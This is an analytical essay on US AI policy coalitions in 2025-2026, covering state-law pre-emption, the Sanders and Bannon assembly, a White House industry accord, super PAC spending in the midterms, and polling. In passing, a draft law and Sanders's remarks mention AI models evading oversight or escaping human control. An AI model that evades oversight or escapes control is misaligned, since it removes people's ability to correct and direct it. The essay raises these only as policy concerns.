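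The senators were less united than the vote suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. The ban's opponents also disagreed about what should happen next. Blackburn was willing to override state laws after Congress had passed protections for children and privacy. Amodei wanted a federal rule requiring AI companies to be open about their safety work. Bowden reports in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* that progressives wanted states to remain free to regulate AI. Many conservatives did too, but not so that states could pass the ethics camp's laws. When Trump renewed his demand for "one Federal Standard" that November, he complained that states were producing "Woke AI", according to Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025).

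Republican leaders looked for other bills to attach the ban to, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. After the ban failed a second time in Congress, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Bannon, California's Newsom and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, all criticised the order, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

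The White House's next approach might have divided its opponents. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* reported that Republicans planned to add pre-emption to a package of children's online safety bills. Campaigners for those bills would then have had to choose between getting a law they had wanted for years and keeping states free to regulate AI.

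Safety groups faced a similar choice in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft federal law. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with revenues above $500 million to publish how they handled catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading oversight. Companies that broke its safety requirements would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of models for three years.

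The draft offered the safety camp a federal law on its main subject, but leading safety groups rejected it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but said that state laws did more for children and consumers. Brad Carson, who ran Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". Both defended their allies' causes as well as their own. The draft left in place state laws on how people use or deploy AI, including most laws on children and consumers, which weakened Steinhauser's objection. Carson had a better argument, that states could act faster than Congress when new dangers appeared.

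The opponents could not protect every state law. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its act on AI discrimination with a weaker one after xAI and the Justice Department sued over the original, though no court had yet ruled. xAI had sided with the safety camp in 2024 by supporting California's bill on catastrophic risk, but that alliance did not extend to the ethics camp's laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which CPSR helped set up in 1994, said Colorado's new law removed many important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

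Obernolte and Trahan later introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan proposed another change, which would make the federal rules a floor, so that states could keep stricter laws but not weaker ones. This would remove the main objection that had held the alliance together, although someone would still have to decide whether a state's law was stricter than the federal one.

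### Sanders, Bannon and superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The introduction mentioned extinction alongside the loss of jobs, freedom and control, so people could sign for different reasons.

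The statement's two conditions combined the camps' critiques. A scientific consensus would satisfy a safety critic, while requiring public support would give people outside the companies a veto. But the statement did not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met or who would enforce the ban, and many signatories would probably have disagreed on both questions.

Their differences became clearer at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the institute held in Washington on 15 September 2026. Nearly 300 people came, including religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other, and both said that technology executives had too much power and too little public trust. Bannon told the audience, "We're not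 doomers," but Sanders also feared that AI would escape human control.

| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pause advanced development | Slow it down |
| Superintelligence | Permanent ban | National regulator |
| Who should act | Congress, and Trump through a treaty | The president, by executive action |
| China | Negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping | Cut off chips and knowledge, remove Chinese nationals from laboratories |

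Bannon and the supporters of a treaty to pause AI have conflicting plans for China. A treaty would need China's cooperation and a way for each country to check on the other, while Bannon wanted as little contact with China as possible. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), he also said that Congress would take too long to pass a law. He wanted the president to act, but the president had said the day before that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax.

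Sanders went further than Bannon on ownership. In 2025 he had called for the government to break up companies such as OpenAI so that AI would benefit ordinary people, a proposal many of Bannon's allies would reject as socialism. A conservative writer had expected this problem in Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI, America had better pay attention*. He shared nearly all of Sanders's fears about jobs, privacy and Silicon Valley's power, but worried that Congress might respond with heavy regulation or by putting progressive values into AI systems.

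The Assembly still had some use. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, supported a pause the next day, and an alliance with Bannon made it harder for Republicans to dismiss the idea as left-wing, even if neither man's plan succeeded.

### The White House accord

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The signatories agreed that companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the controls, and hire outside auditors. Trump called the document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

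In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who had negotiated binding agreements with companies examined the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" introduce the controls, which is wording nobody can prove they have violated. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards. Critics who had called Amodei's plan for a slower pace a cartel had reason to dislike that promise most, since it brought the largest companies together without obliging them to do much.

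Safety critics mainly complained that the accord would not work. Jeff Ladish, a safety advocate, wrote that "self-regulation isn’t working", according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Gary Marcus noted that the accord did not mention the slower pace that several signatories had supported two weeks earlier. He also thought it amounted to an agreement "not to give the public a voice", which is a power critique. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor, objected that companies could define safety for themselves.

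The Working Families Party, a left-wing party with union support, focused on who was making the promise. Its director, Maurice Mitchell, said Americans could not trust a rich industry to regulate itself and accused Trump of putting his own wealth ahead of their safety, according to Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026). Science for the People had objected to the biologists' self-regulation in similar terms in the 1970s. Safety critics and power critics both wanted binding law, and the accord gave them no reason to discuss what the law should contain.

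Amodei had asked for legislation but signed anyway, perhaps because he thought a weak agreement was better than none and the text allowed for later laws. His critics on the left probably saw the photograph of him with Trump and the other executives as confirmation that Anthropic belonged with the companies rather than their opponents.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

The industry had also been spending on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The network wanted one national framework with light rules. Carson and a former Republican congressman, Chris Stewart, then founded Public First to support candidates who favoured stricter regulation. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Anthropic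 had provided half of the $80 million that Public First's main committee had raised by then.

The two sides' main target was Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan. He had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. An early advertisement against him said he would "crush innovation" and that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried supported him. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found the claim about Bankman-Fried inaccurate, although people connected with effective altruism had donated to Bores. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

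NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals after the November elections:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Public First outspent Leading the Future on Bores by nearly two to one and still lost, so money alone cannot explain the result. Leading the Future's high success rate doesn't show much about the effect of its spending either, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Several candidates it backed in closer races lost, including Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections,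 according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

The winning candidates Public First backed included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a Colorado legislator who had worked on his state's AI law. But the group also helped defeat a progressive, Nida Allam, in North Carolina. It spent more than $1.6 million supporting her opponent, the Democratic incumbent Valerie Foushee, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Foushee co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI, which made her useful to a group that wanted legislation. A critic of corporate power could see this as an AI company choosing which Democrat would regulate it.

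A third group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June to oppose politicians the AI industry supported. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, it spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California, and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. Guardrails Alliance and Public First both supported state laws, but Public First's largest donor was an AI company, while Guardrails Alliance's founder, Shaunna Thomas, described siding with the technology industry as a catastrophe for politicians.

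Leading the Future had trouble with its own allies. Its plan to support both parties angered the White House because one of its two leaders had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. After Bores's defeat, many OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation. Conway, who had lobbied against SB 1047, said in October that he would not donate again. In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship after endorsing state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

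Democrats who campaigned against technology companies did well in November, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Miller and colleagues treat this as a rejection of the industry, but Republicans were losing across the country anyway, and voters who disliked data centres were often worried about their electricity bills. The results don't show how many of these voters feared a rogue AI, a company with too much power or a higher bill.

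### What pollsters asked voters

The polls do not separate these fears well. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults thought the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Someone could agree because they fear killer robots or because they fear stolen medical records. The answers show that people would accept slower progress, but not whom they want the rules to restrain.

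The poll the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement was clearer about safety. In it, 64% of Americans said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. But a respondent who wanted no company to own such a system, however safe, had to give the same answer as someone who worried only about whether it could be controlled.

Support for SB 1047 in polls depended heavily on how the question was worded. The bill's sponsors claimed the support of 77% of California voters, while opponents published a poll that described the bill in hostile terms. Supporters and opponents then agreed on a neutral description, and 62% of Californians were in favour and 25% against, according to Astral Codex Ten. This last poll is the most reliable of the three, and it suggests that the bill was popular even when described fairly. It does not show which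 part people liked, because the bill combined safety duties with public computing.

A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 asked more directly about trust in companies. About six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and slightly more said the same about the government's ability to regulate it. "Responsibly" could mean carefully or fairly, so the answer again fits both critiques. The distrust of government is a problem for both camps, because most of their remedies depend on a regulator.

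After the 2026 elections, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites an exit poll in which 56% called "AI and data centers" crucial or a major factor in their decision. Before the vote, HR News had reported that people did not rank AI high among the issues that mattered to them. These findings can both be true, because voters can call AI a major factor without ranking it above prices or health care.

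A better poll question would ask whether people worry more about a company whose reliable AI lets it dominate the economy or a public laboratory whose AI might escape. Until pollsters ask something like this, politicians can claim that voters support either critique. The ambiguity probably helps alliances form, because neither camp has to admit that its concern is the less popular one.

### Two explanations

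Whether these alliances held seems to have depended more on whether one ally's remedy obstructed another's than on whether they were blocking a law or writing one. SB 1047's supporters agreed on a detailed law, and came back with another after the veto, because CalCompute did not get in the way of safety testing. Bannon's plan to cut off China, however, would get in the way of Sanders's treaty. The opposition to OpenAI's restructuring also lasted longest where the charities' demand for money and the researchers' demand for control were compatible. Another explanation is that people join together to stop a measure and then fall out over what should replace it. This fits Sanders and Bannon, and the fight over state laws, where musicians, safety researchers and Republican governors could all oppose the same provision, but it does not fit SB 1047.

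The other explanation is that alliances last only while the camps need each other's votes or money. The CalCompute deal supports this, since the safety camp gained a progressive sponsor and the sponsor gained a place for its own proposal. So does Foushee's primary, where Public First had enough money to choose a candidate without asking the left. Yet Conway and Brockman withheld money from Leading the Future while it was still preparing for an election, because staying had become embarrassing or damaging to them. The safety groups that rejected the draft federal law in June also gave up something they wanted. They may have expected to need their allies later, but treating every act of loyalty as a hidden need would make the explanation impossible to test.

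Trahan's proposal for a federal floor will test both explanations more fairly when Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. If states can keep stricter laws, safety groups can accept a federal law on catastrophic risk without giving up their allies' laws on discrimination, children or privacy. But the bill will need 60 votes in the Senate, and its sponsors may have to offer Republicans some pre-emption of state laws to get them. The safety groups would then have to decide how much pre-emption of their allies' laws they would accept to get the federal law.
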